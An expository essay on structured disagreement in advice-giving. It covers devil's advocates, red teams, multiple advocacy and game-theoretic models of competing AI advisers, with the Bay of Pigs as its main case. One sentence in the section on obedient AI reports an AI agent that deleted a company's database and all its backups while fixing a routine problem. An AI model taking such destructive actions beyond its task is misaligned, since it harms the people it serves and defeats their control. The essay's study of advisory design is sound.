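# Structured Disagreement as Protection Against Bad Judgment: Devil's Advocates, Red Teams, Multiple Advocacy and Competing AI Advisers

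## What structured disagreement is and what it is meant to prevent

Structured disagreement is any arrangement that makes sure a principal hears a case against the favoured option before deciding. The principal is the person or body that advisers serve and that makes the decision, such as a president, a company board, or a private person asking a chatbot whether to change careers. The people around powerful principals depend on them for posts and access, so they tend to pass on fewer objections. Churches, governments and companies have tried to counter this by giving somebody the job of objecting, and some writers on artificial intelligence now want AI advisers to do part of that job.

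The Bay of Pigs invasion is the best-known case of an objection that went unspoken when it was needed. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy approved a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan to land a brigade of Cuban exiles in Cuba, about 1,400 men according to the National Archives' *The Ex-Men Did It* (2021). The planners hoped that Cubans would join the brigade and overthrow Fidel Castro, but no uprising came. Over 100 of the attackers died and Castro's forces captured more than 1,100, according to the History channel's *The Bay of Pigs invasion begins*. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, thought the landing was a mistake and had told Kennedy so in writing. In the meetings, however, he asked only what he later called "a few timid questions". The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, quotes him as saying that he "bitterly reproached" himself for his silence.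 Kennedy later considered dismantling the CIA, as documents posted by the National Security Archive (2026) show, and he asked Schlesinger to study how the British ran their intelligence service.

Janis built a theory on silences of this sort. He used the word "groupthink", which William H. Whyte had coined in 1952 according to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. They absorb the group's norms and come to believe sincerely that the plan is sound, unlike people who deliberately keep quiet because they fear punishment. The danger therefore grows as members come to like and trust one another, and inviting them to speak up doesn't help if they have no doubts left to voice. Schlesinger doesn't fit this account well, because he knew he had doubts and kept them to himself.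 Real groups presumably include both people who hide their doubts and people who no longer have any.

The theory has had a mixed reception. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* describes great interest from textbook writers but very little empirical work. Janis wrote, in a passage that EBSCO reproduces, that he got the idea from Schlesinger's chapters on the invasion, so his main source is a participant explaining his own conduct after the fact. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes a "runaway norm" within the group as an alternative explanation. Other scholars, using declassified papers that Janis never had, think group loyalty mattered less than Kennedy's wish to avoid a political loss. If they are right, a better debate about beaches and aircraft might have changed little, because Kennedy was weighing the political risk. On any of these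 explanations, several people close to the President thought the plan was bad, and it went ahead anyway.

### The designs

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever they believe. The name comes from the Catholic Church's procedure for declaring saints. Pope Sixtus V established the office of Promoter of the Faith in 1587, and its holder, a canon lawyer, had to look for flaws in the candidate's character and in the evidence for the miracles. "God's advocate" argued for canonization. Pope John Paul II reduced the office's powers in 1983. Janis wanted a more casual version, in which at least one member of the group took the role whenever a meeting evaluated policy alternatives. The investment firm Finchwood Capital goes further. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains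 to Schlitz that once the firm's staff have chosen a stock, they spend several days writing out why the choice is wrong and then answer questions on what they have written.

Dialectical inquiry goes beyond attacking a plan. It sets the plan against a full counter-plan built on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. The method goes back to Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), which held that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and should also suggest better ones. According to University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, the participants finish by pooling the assumptions that featured most in the debate and discarding the unacceptable ones. Where two assumptions still compete, they rework them until both sides can accept the result, or devise a simple test to decide between them. They then draw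 up a new plan. The method rests on the principle, which *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* puts into mathematical form, that people understand an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate about it. A counter-plan for Cuba might have assumed that nobody would rise against Castro, and its makers would then have had to work out what 1,400 men could usefully do.

A red team is a group charged with attacking a plan or assessment from outside it, often by taking the adversary's point of view. (AI companies use the term differently, for people who probe a model for unsafe behaviour.) Janis uses Pearl Harbor as an example of what can happen without that point of view. Admiral Kimmel's staff made no attempt to see the situation as Japan's leaders saw it, and convinced themselves that Japan would never dare to attack Hawaii, because it would certainly lose the war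 that followed. Two of Janis's remedies are close to red teams, though he doesn't call them that. He wanted organisations to set several outside groups to work on the same question under different leaders, and policymakers facing a rival to spend perhaps a whole session writing alternative scenarios of the rival's intentions.

Governments already contain plenty of disagreement, and multiple advocacy is an attempt to use it. The political scientist Alexander George proposed the design in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Advisers who hold different views argue them before the principal, while a custodian-manager who argues for no policy keeps the debate balanced. Kennedy's meeting on Cuba on 4 April 1961 illustrates the problem it is meant to address. General Gray's summary notes of the meeting appear in the same State Department volume as Lemnitzer's *Memorandum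 From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1961). Kennedy said that he would prefer to slip the exiles in by units of 200 to 250 men and build up from there. A CIA colonel replied that small landings would alert Castro, who would eliminate the groups one by one. Gray recorded nobody defending the President's alternative, so its only recorded assessment came from an officer of the agency promoting the larger landing.

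With competing advisers, the principal puts the same question to two or more advisers who have some reason to differ, such as opposed interests. In the AI version, the advisers are systems from independent developers. The principal compares the answers without having to stage a debate, and relies on the advisers not all making the same mistake.

The designs differ on two points that matter for how well they can be expected to work.

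| Design | Does the dissenter believe the case? | Attack or alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Not necessarily | Attack |
| Dialectical inquiry | Not necessarily | A full counter-plan |
| Red team | Not necessarily; members may argue as the adversary would | Mostly attack |
| Multiple advocacy | Yes | Each advocate argues for an option |
| Competing advisers | People may; whether an AI system believes anything is disputed | Usually a separate recommendation |

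Whether objectors believe what they argue matters if Nemeth is right that a role-played challenge has less power than a sincere one to make people rethink, a claim that psychologists have tested in the laboratory. Alternatives matter because an objector who only attacks a plan leaves the principal to find another one alone. Schlesinger's memorandum of 5 April illustrates the need for them. Calling off the invasion had drawbacks. Kennedy would have had to demobilise and resettle the men in training in Guatemala, he might have seemed to lose his nerve, and Castro would have gained prestige. Schlesinger admitted that these points weighed heavily with him and concluded that the risks of going ahead only "slightly" outweighed them. He then suggested putting the men into Cuba quietly as a way out.

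### Why obedient AI raises the question

Much work on AI safety aims to keep systems under the control of the people they serve. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it. Such proposals respond to the fear that capable systems will escape human control, and there are already small examples of systems doing what nobody wanted. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an AI agent that tried to fix a problem in a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues instead that the danger is AI doing exactly what people ask. But its examples are mostly badly specified goals that led systems to act in ways their owners didn't intend, such as a video recommender that maximised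 engagement by promoting controversy.

Suppose an AI system understands what its principal means and carries it out well, but the principal is wrong. Better alignment between the two would only make the system carry out the mistake more faithfully. A principal in Potham and Harms's scheme keeps the power to reverse course, which is very useful once he has noticed the error, but Kennedy had that power too. The aim of empowering a principal also allows the system to warn him, and an obedient system might do this very well. But somebody has to design it to give warnings, and the principal has to take notice of them.

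One proposed remedy is an AI adviser that openly disagrees with its user. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft instructions for such an adviser. It would disagree more readily when the stakes are high, and would ask whether a momentous decision deserves more time, more people or more information. After disagreeing, it would still help, within its ordinary limits on harm, because the decision belongs to the user. The author wrote four imagined requests and compared the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the answers he hoped for. One request came from the head of an AI company whose safety team recommended a pause in development while rivals were apparently not pausing. The models mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely challenged how the executive was making the decision. This is weak evidence because it rests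 on four prompts and one reader's judgement, and the author calls his conclusions very tentative.

An adviser following the draft would also hold back a point that the user might find preachy and skip a reframing likely to frustrate him, though it would have more freedom to press on as the stakes rose. This is an old problem, since courtiers made much the same calculation. In another of the sample conversations, an executive at OpenAI dismisses the worries of the company's alignment team (the researchers who try to make AI systems act as intended) as "sci-fi nonsense" and asks how to present a minimal allocation of computing power to them. The model answer disagrees in a few sentences and then offers him an honest way to explain the low allocation, so he hears an objection but may not consider it.

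### Producing, delivering and weighing an objection

All of these designs work only if somebody produces a real objection, the objection reaches the principal, and the principal weighs it. A design that does well at one of these steps can still be useless if it fails at another. The Bay of Pigs decision involved failures at all three.

The clearest failure of production concerned the plan to destroy Castro's air force. The CIA's planners believed that obsolete B-26 bombers could do this in a surprise attack before the landing, and by Janis's account none of Kennedy's advisers questioned them about it. The bombers flew on 15 April, missed many of their targets and left most of the air force intact, as JFK Library's *The Bay of Pigs* relates. Schlesinger made good objections, but to other parts of the plan. In an earlier note to Kennedy, *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger)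 to President Kennedy*, he warned that the world would blame the United States for any action, however well disguised, and that the new administration would squander its goodwill. In April he added that the evidence for an uprising was inconclusive. He did not ask about the bombers in either memorandum, so even a dissenter with direct access to the President did not raise one of the plan's worst weaknesses.

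Three other officials opposed the plan: Chester Bowles, the second man at the State Department; Roger Hilsman, the department's intelligence chief; and Edward R. Murrow, who ran the US Information Agency. Janis writes that Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass their objections on to the group. Janis also writes that Attorney General Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him not to push any further, since the President had made up his mind. Yet in early February, according to a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation quotes, the President had told his security adviser that he wanted any differences between the agencies brought to his attention. It is unclear what Rusk himself told the President. Gray's notes have Rusk opposing the plan on 4 April, while Time's *How the Cuban Invasion Failed* reports that when the President asked him directly, he said he was for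 it.

Senator William Fulbright's objection got as far as the last step, at which it should have been weighed. Kennedy invited him to the meeting of 4 April, where he spoke against the plan in front of everyone. Janis writes that the President then moved to another item without asking the group for reactions. Gray, who wrote up his notes five weeks later, records that Kennedy turned to the size of the landing parties. His account is compatible with Janis's but too brief to confirm it. An objection is weighed if it has some chance of changing the decision, and an observer can seldom tell whether it had that chance. Kennedy could have tested Fulbright's argument and still gone ahead with good reason. Half-measures make it even harder to tell. In Time's account, Kennedy did know that Bowles and Adlai Stevenson disliked the plan, and in deference to them he made two rulings that helped to undermine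 it without calling it off.

Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of the following year, when nearly the same men used new procedures and did much better. But a case history cannot show what would have happened under the old procedures. *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* notes that field studies had found participants generally positive about the technique but had not shown that it led to better plans. Experimenters can compare groups with and without an objector, but people in laboratory groups don't risk their careers by speaking up.

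## George's theory of multiple advocacy and its critics

Alexander George based multiple advocacy on case histories, though he knew they could prove little. In a note to his 1972 paper, he wrote that even less could be said about the merits of rival ways of making foreign policy than about rival ways of managing a company, a subject on which psychologists still disagreed after a great deal of research. He still thought he could improve on both a strong central staff that works out the president's options and unregulated bargaining among departments.

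### Between central control and bargaining

When George wrote, the central staff was the main subject of debate. The National Security Council (NSC) brings together the president's senior advisers on foreign and defence policy. Under President Richard Nixon, its staff, led by Henry Kissinger, ordered studies from the departments and reviewed the alternatives. These studies could bring the president a question that the departments preferred to avoid. For instance, only the Army really wanted biological weapons, but neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political damage of recommending a change. The political scientist I. M. Destler, whom George quotes on the matter, gave the new studies much of the credit for Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons.

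George objected that central control tends to discourage or neutralise disagreement that could help a president. When a staff drafts all the options, some may have no supporters, and several observers had already complained of "straw man" options. Centralisation also makes the leader's blind spots matter more. Renshon and Renshon (2008) argue in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* that Nixon's reforms reduced bureaucratic distortions but gave more room to individual ones.

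Unregulated bargaining among officials preserves disagreement. The economist Charles Lindblom had defended it as "partisan mutual adjustment", in which each official pursues his own agency's aims and adjusts to what the others do, and a tolerable policy emerges without anyone directing it. But the best bargainer may not be the best informed, a point George took from the defence analyst Henry Rowen. Renshon and Renshon also explain that officials who want to protect their status and their organisation's territory negotiate with each other before anything goes to the president, who then sees fewer options and faces a group already committed to one of them.

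In multiple advocacy, partisans argue for their own positions and a manager oversees the debate. George cited mathematical work showing that a system with redundant parts can be more reliable than any of its parts. That holds only if the parts don't all fail together, and officials who read the same cables may make the same mistakes. He also cited an experiment by Joseph Bower, who in 1965 set up 58 mock budget committees of three Harvard business students each. In some committees the members had the same interests, and in others their interests differed. Conflict had some value for solving the problem, but severe conflict could prevent a group from agreeing. Bower's committees apparently had no leaders. George suggested that a leader who listened to the argument and then decided alone might keep the benefit and avoid the deadlock. This was a conjecture, though a president does decide in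 roughly that way.

### Three tasks and nine malfunctions

Multiple advocacy gives the executive three tasks, which George listed at the start of the paper. He must make sure that the range of interesting options on an issue has advocates. He must equalise the resources those advocates need, or compensate for the differences. And he must find and correct malfunctions in the process before they harm his choice.

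Besides staff, George counted as resources access to the president, the president's trust, and the ability to find allies in Congress or the press. He also included responsibility for carrying out the policy, which gives an official more influence over it. A small agency with a good argument may lack all of these.

The malfunctions are of nine types, and each can be illustrated from the episodes George studied:

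1. The president and his advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond. In June 1950 Harry Truman's circle defined North Korea's attack on the South in a way that left one course of action to consider.
2. The advisers disagree, but their debate leaves out relevant options. One former official claimed that Lyndon Johnson's advisers converged on bombing North Vietnam although he had asked them for all the options.
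3. An unpopular option has no advocate. Nobody is on record as defending Kennedy's idea of slipping the Cuban exiles ashore in small units.
4. The advisers settle their differences out of the president's sight and bring him a unanimous recommendation. Johnson risked something like this in 1964 over the multilateral force, a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, until his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, intervened.
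5. The advisers agree privately that the president must face a hard decision, and none of them tells him. In early November 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson and others dreaded that General Douglas MacArthur's advance in Korea would bring in China. They considered a change in his orders and did not act on it.
6. The president depends on a single channel of information. During the Dominican crisis of April 1965, Washington made a deliberate effort to get a second account of events only after deciding to intervene openly.
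7. Only the advocates of a plan have tested its assumptions. The CIA's confidence in its old bombers at the Bay of Pigs is an example.
8. The president hears an adviser's negative judgement and does not ask anyone qualified to examine it. Senator Fulbright's speech against the Cuban landing seems to have met this fate.
9. The president takes comfort in a consensus without finding out how firm it is or how his advisers reached it. Kennedy had the apparent support of Dean Rusk, whose position on the landing differs from one account to another.

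These are faults of procedure. George counted it as a malfunction whenever the process failed to perform a task that rational decision-making requires, and he judged the quality of a decision separately from its results, which also depend on later events. Some of his cases don't fit the list neatly. He pointed out that Acheson's fear of China had faded by late November 1950 because the Chinese troops had vanished from the battlefield, so silence in front of the President can explain only part of what went wrong.

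George's best example of a good debate was the one that preceded Dwight Eisenhower's 1954 decision not to intervene in Indochina to relieve the French at Dien Bien Phu. George called the advocacy unusually vigorous and effective, but conceded that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for their arguments. The Army seems to have formally submitted General Matthew Ridgway's study of the question after Eisenhower had made up his mind. Well-matched advocates can all be badly informed, and a president who watches them argue may become more confident than he should be.

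### The custodian-manager

George gave the job of running the debate to the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, now called the national security adviser. In George's theory, this "custodian-manager" should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policies in public, guard the president's personal power, or carry out decisions already made. Cabinet members will not trust him to run the debate fairly if he is also arguing for a policy. If he has defended a policy in public, he has a reason to keep its critics out of the debate, and if he is carrying it out, he has a reason to believe it is going well. Guarding the president's power might tempt him to drop an option because it would be embarrassing.

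Robert Cutler, a special assistant to Eisenhower, came closest to being a model. George quotes a former member of the NSC staff as saying that Eisenhower's special assistants were mostly not foreign-policy experts and "not, by and large, independent sources of power and advice". Eisenhower's administration also ran Project Solarium, a 1953 exercise in which teams argued for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union.

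Suppose a friendly government is losing a civil war and the Defense Department proposes sending 20,000 troops. Defense has sixty people working on the question, the State Department has eight and the foreign-aid agency has two. State prefers a negotiated settlement. The aid agency's two specialists think that the government will fall whatever Washington does and that the United States should stay out.

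The custodian would start well before the president's meeting by asking what problem the troops are meant to solve and who will speak for each serious option. If he learned that the Secretary of State was about to drop his objections in return for control of any later peace talks, he would tell the Secretary that the president wants to hear them. Finding an advocate for staying out is harder, because the two specialists who favor it are junior and their director doesn't want a fight with the generals. The custodian would look for a senior person who believes in that option, outside the government if necessary.

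Next the custodian would deal with the difference in staff. Defense will arrive with maps, a timetable and casualty estimates, while the others may have three pages each. He could get State and the aid agency the same intelligence reports that Defense has, lend them analysts, and give them time with the president. George wanted the people in such groups to have enough weight, competence and skill in persuasion, so the custodian would also care about who presents each case. Even with this help, a team of two could not do the work of a staff of sixty. For some questions, such as the cost of evacuating civilians if the government falls, he would have to ask Defense's planners to work on an option they oppose, and they might not try very hard.

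The custodian would then look for the proposal's assumptions. Suppose it depends on the government's army continuing to fight after the Americans land, and the only evidence that it will comes from the American officers who train it. The president would then be relying on a single source with a stake in the answer. The custodian would send someone else to look, and ask analysts with no part in the plan to assess it.

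At the meeting the president hears the three cases in person, and the advocates answer each other. The custodian makes no recommendation. If the president passes over an objection, the custodian asks for two days to have it examined. If everybody suddenly agrees, the custodian finds out afterwards who still has doubts and why they kept quiet. Once the president has decided, the custodian leaves the operation to other people.

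### Destler's reply and George's rejoinder

Much of multiple advocacy depends on powerful people doing what the custodian asks. In *Comment*, published with the original paper, Destler (1972) argued that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid very little attention to how its holder would get the leverage to perform it. He considered Cutler a poor precedent because Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than a custodian would need. He admitted that nobody could measure such leverage or predict whether the role would survive in a bureaucracy, but he didn't think this justified ignoring the problem.

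In the example, the Secretary of Defense could refuse to let his planners work on the aid agency's option. The custodian would have to appeal to the president, and he couldn't do that every week. A White House official's influence usually comes from the president's confidence in him. Officials probably win that confidence most often by giving good advice, but George didn't want the custodian to give advice.

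Destler was also concerned with what happens after a decision. He quoted Kissinger, who said it was "nonsense" to think that officials consistently carry out a presidential order, and that he had to spend considerable time seeing that they did. The need to get a decision carried out also affects the debate before it. Destler cites Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice also chooses between advisers. Such a president will pay more attention to the person who must carry out the decision, and will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on it. So the two specialists at the aid agency could have the better argument, present it well and still lose, because the president will need his Secretary of Defense afterwards. A custodian can equalise the advisers' staff and time in the room, but not how much the president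 needs each of them. This objection seems to deserve more weight than the complaint about leverage, because a better custodian could not fix the problem.

Multiple advocacy also takes time. *A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos* (Wilt, 2021) lists enough time for debate among the conditions in George's paper. George accepted that a crisis strains the system just when a president most needs it. Even feeling short of time can do harm. Renshon and Renshon describe an experiment in which Mann and Tan gave two groups the same number of minutes for a task but told one to hurry. The hurried group came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about consequences.

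A wide debate is also hard to keep secret, since more people know the plan and the losers have a reason to talk. President Johnson disliked dissent partly because he feared it would leak, according to Destler and Daalder's *In the Shadow* (2019). He didn't enjoy debating options either. Bundy adapted by passing on fewer alternative views and arguing more for his own, particularly on Vietnam, where he became another advocate of escalation.

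Other presidents have wanted something between Cutler and the later Bundy. *The Role of the National Security Adviser* (2019) finds that presidents since Kennedy have clearly wanted the same person to manage the process honestly and to give advice, and that some advisers have balanced the two skillfully. George's separation of these roles may therefore be stricter than the job requires, and it is certainly stricter than most presidents have asked for. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, traces a similar move from broker to advocate by Zbigniew Brzezinski. Mitchell, in *Building Effective Advisory System*, doubts George's prescription more generally because it requires presidents to adapt to a system that may not suit the way they think.

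In *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, George (1972) named six occasions on which he thought multiple advocacy had been useful. Three came from his original paper: Indochina in 1954, the multilateral force and the Cuban missile crisis. He added the Formosa Straits crisis of 1954–55, the Quemoy crisis of 1958 and the Laos crisis of 1961, in which it "appears to have helped" to curb the choice of questionable options. He also complained that Destler had said nothing about the drawbacks of Nixon's centralised system, including the severe role conflict in Kissinger's position.

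The cases are a fair answer to anyone who thinks that real governments can't hold such debates, but they give little support to the custodian role. In some accounts of the multilateral force, Bundy was a neutral watchdog protecting Johnson's options, but in others, which George himself cites, he secretly opposed the plan and had waited for the right moment to act. If those accounts are right, the President heard the other side because his manager broke the rule against advocacy. George reasonably asked for a comparison with Nixon's system, since every arrangement has drawbacks. But he went on to describe Destler as apparently supporting that system, which is hard to reconcile with Destler's stated preference for a team under the Secretary of State. George's rejoinder does little to resolve the problem of leverage that Destler had raised.

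### The reassessment of 2002

Thirty years later, in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, George and Eric Stern (2002) described presidents as steering between excessive conformity and destructive conflict among their advisers. They found that devil's advocacy gave some help against conformity but was very difficult to put into practice. They considered multiple advocacy the more comprehensive design. A devil's advocate can raise an objection but cannot give a weak agency more analysts or stop two strong ones from making a private deal. George had also noted in 1972 that an administration could easily domesticate its devil's advocates, so that their objections became routine.

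Scholars have given more attention to the danger of too much conflict since George's first paper. In *Groupthink or Deadlock*, Kowert uses the Eisenhower and Reagan administrations to argue that too much advice can paralyse policy, depending on the leader's style. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, Mintz and Wayne describe "polythink", in which members of a group see a problem in so many different ways that confusion and leaks follow. A custodian who brings in an extra advocate for every neglected option could make both problems worse.

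George and Stern concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved policymaking and uncovered avoidable errors, but George was judging his own proposal, which is a reason for some caution. They also reported that presidents had applied it unevenly, which made it difficult to evaluate. If an administration holds open debates but has no neutral manager, supporters may credit multiple advocacy for a good decision and blame a bad one on the missing manager, so it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

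By 1997, Renshon and Renshon report, George had loosened his standard for a good process and held that a sound decision doesn't always need a thorough search through the options. A leader may legitimately steer discussion away from options he has already rejected for good reasons, as Kennedy did in the missile crisis. This is sensible, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a president closed a discussion for good reasons or because he was tired of hearing objections.

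The ideal test would compare similar decisions made by the same president with and without multiple advocacy. Kennedy's two Cuban crises come close, and two of George's students compared them using a psychologist's rules for leading a discussion. They found that Kennedy broke most of the rules over the Bay of Pigs and acted in line with them in the missile crisis. However, the students knew how each crisis had ended, and Kennedy had eighteen more months of experience by the second. Such pairs are also uncommon because, as Mitchell finds, presidents rarely change an advisory system once it is running. Most comparisons are therefore between the systems of different presidents, who also differ in many other ways.

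## Economic models of competing advisers with their own interests

George counted on a neutral manager to get useful advice out of partisan officials. Economists have asked how much useful advice the officials' conflicting interests could produce without a manager. In their models, an adviser knows something that the principal needs, cares which decision the principal makes, and chooses what to reveal accordingly. The results are theorems, so they hold wherever their assumptions hold, but they can't establish whether a real president or AI company meets those assumptions.

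### Evidence that advisers can hide but not fake

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If advisers can withhold documents but cannot forge them, a shrewd principal may need only one adviser. Suppose a contractor has tested a bridge design and obtained a safety score from 1 to 10. If the contractor shows nothing, the principal assumes the score is 1. A contractor with a score of 2 or more would therefore rather show it, so only a score of 1 stays hidden, which is what the principal assumed.

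The principal has to know that the test exists and what the contractor would like him to believe. Nobody around Kennedy asked about the old bombers before the Bay of Pigs, and a principal who hasn't thought of a weakness can't infer anything from his advisers' silence about it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among advisers is not generally enough to protect a decision maker who is naive or poorly informed. It can be enough if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, since a fact one adviser wants to hide is then likely to be one another wants to reveal. It can also be enough if the decision maker is trying to advance the advisers' own welfare. In other settings he needs both competing advisers and sophisticated scepticism about what they show him.

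These advisers already have the evidence, but usually somebody has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two paid partisans may find more than one neutral investigator. In its model, the principal cannot observe how hard anyone searched, so he can only base pay on the decision. Evidence may exist for changing a policy in one direction, in the opposite direction, or both. If both kinds are found, they cancel out and the principal leaves the policy alone, as he would if nobody had found anything.

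Suppose each search succeeds 40% of the time and a neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the policy changes. If he searches one side only, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching the other side as well raises this to only 48%, because the policy stays the same if both searches succeed. Suppose instead that two advocates do one search each, and each earns the bonus if the policy moves her way. By searching, an advocate raises her chance from zero to 24%, since she must succeed and her opponent must fail. The same bonus therefore gives her three times as much reason to do the second search. If searches succeed more than half the time, the second search lowers the neutral investigator's chance of earning the bonus, so a larger bonus doesn't give him a reason to do it.

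*Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents. The argument therefore does not depend, as it may seem to, on the principal being unable to pay for the evidence itself. A more serious difficulty is that an advocate has no reason to report evidence that helps the other side. Each side's evidence comes out only if that side has the means to look for it, which is why George wanted to equalise the advocates' resources.

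### Advice that nobody can check

Vaccari (2023) points out that information is often not fully verifiable and that advisers can misreport it without excessive effort or penalty. In the extreme case, advisers can say anything without penalty and nothing they say can be verified. Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied this case in *A Model of Expertise*, where experts know everything relevant but each prefer a somewhat different decision from the one that suits the principal. A single expert then withholds a lot. Suppose a general always wants a few thousand more troops than the president would want if he knew the facts. If the president believed the general's figure, the general would inflate it. The president expects this and doesn't believe an exact figure, so the general can credibly convey only something rough, such as "few" or "many".

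Krishna and Morgan found that when two experts lean the same way, as two generals might, it is never beneficial to consult both. When they lean in opposite directions, it is always beneficial, though some information stays hidden if each expert speaks only once. Adding a chance for rebuttal can bring out all of it. This result gives a reason besides fairness for having advocates answer each other in front of the president, as they did in George's design. But in a 1999 version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan added that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". An adviser who would recommend war whatever the facts gives the principal no information about them, and neither does a pacifist who would always oppose it.

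The claim that a second expert with the same bias never helps assumes that both experts already know everything. Real advisers know different things, so two hawks with separate sources may both be worth hearing. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, analyse a leader who can consult either of two kinds of adviser. One has views close to the leader's, but his information is imprecise or overlaps with what the leader already knows. The other is more biased but has independent or better information. The leader faces a trade-off because an adviser he trusts completely may only repeat his own mistakes.

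### Committing to a rule in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) began another family of models, in which the adviser commits to a rule for what to reveal before learning the facts. This assumption is odd for an adviser such as a general, but it fits an AI company fairly well, because the company fixes a model's weights before anybody uses it.

Collina, Goel and colleagues give a courtroom example in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026). A judge believes that two thirds of defendants are guilty, and she scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The defence lawyer wants acquittals, so he commits to reporting "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she acquits when they are tied. She therefore acquits two thirds of defendants, although only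 one third are innocent. The prosecutor wants convictions and expects the judge to convict if she hears nothing, so he commits to telling her nothing. The judge averages 5/3 by listening to both lawyers, the same as she would by convicting everyone without listening to anyone. With full information, she would average 2.

The lawyers' interests are opposed, and their utilities add up to the judge's. The judge still does badly because each lawyer planned as if the other did not exist. If the prosecutor took the defence into account, he would gain by exposing the guilty defendants whom the defence was passing off as innocent. People who compare two chatbots may be in the judge's position if the developers never considered that anyone would make that comparison.

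Gentzkow and Kamenica found in *Competition in Persuasion* (2016) that having several advisers has an ambiguous effect in general on how much is revealed. Competing advisers are sure to reveal at least as much as colluding ones only if each can always add to what the others have disclosed. When full disclosure is possible, it is always an equilibrium, because if two advisers disclose everything, neither can hide anything by changing only his own disclosure rule. But the same game may have other equilibria in which less is disclosed, and the principal can't choose among them. Collina and colleagues therefore set out to prove a result that holds in every equilibrium.

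### The convex hull condition

Their game has one user and several AI companies, and each company has its own preferences about what the user does.

1. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its system will reply to anything the user might write.
2. The user learns the rules and decides how to question the systems and how to act on their answers.
3. A case comes up, such as a patient. The user observes some facts about it, and the systems have access to others.
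4. The user talks to each system separately for a fixed number of rounds, then chooses an action.
5. The user and every company receive a payoff that depends on the action and on the true state of the world.

In equilibrium, no company can do better by changing only its own rule. The benchmark is what the user would get from a single perfectly aligned system, one whose maker wants exactly what she wants.

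No company has to come close to that. The assumption concerns the market as a whole: the user's utility function must lie near the convex hull of the companies' utility functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In symbols, every action $a$ and every state of the world $y$ must satisfy

$$-\varepsilon \;\le\; u(a,y)-c-\sum_{i} w_i\,v_i(a,y) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Here $u(a,y)$ is the user's utility from action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and $v_i(a,y)$ is company $i$'s. The weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1, and $c$ is a constant. The expression in the middle is the gap between the user's utility and the weighted average of the companies' utilities, shifted by $c$. The condition limits that gap to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Suitable weights must exist, but nobody has to know them or calculate the average.

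If the user is fully rational, she gets at least the benchmark minus $2\varepsilon$ in every equilibrium. Any company could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned company would use, and the user would then get at least the benchmark, whichever company switched. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, so the weighted sum of their gains and losses from the switch cannot be positive. By the convex hull condition, that sum is almost exactly the user's own gain from the switch, so she can't gain much either. The factor of 2 appears because the approximation is used once for the payoffs before the switch and once for those after it.

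This version requires a lot of the user, who must know every company's rule, question all the systems in the best possible way, and draw the correct conclusions. An aligned system must also be able to teach her exactly which action is best. Otherwise her decision might depend on which company made the switch, and the companies' gains could no longer be added together.

Another version of the theorem assumes a simpler user, who honestly reports in every round how good she now thinks each option is. At the end she chooses with some randomness, so that better options are more likely but not certain, which economists call quantal response. Because a small change in her beliefs makes only a small change in her behaviour, an aligned system only has to teach her roughly how good each option is. The theorem also requires that her information and the systems' information be substitutes, so that having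 one makes the other less useful. This is true of two doctors who read the same blurred scan, but not of two people who each know half of the combination to a safe.

Her result then falls short of the best possible by the $2\varepsilon$, a loss from choosing randomly, and an error that shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With three options and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula guarantees a result within 0.25 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, only after more than $10^{24}$ rounds of conversation. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

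In the most practical version, the user tries out all the systems, works out how well she would do with each, and then uses only the best one, as an employer might sign a contract with one provider after a trial period. She again gets at least the benchmark minus $2\varepsilon$, with no assumption about how information is distributed. If she were doing worse than that, any company could win her over by offering the aligned rule, and at least one of them would prefer the result. The companies in this model care only about what she ends up doing, not about being chosen. The user must still be able to measure how good a system's advice is for her, which is harder for a question about war than for one about films.

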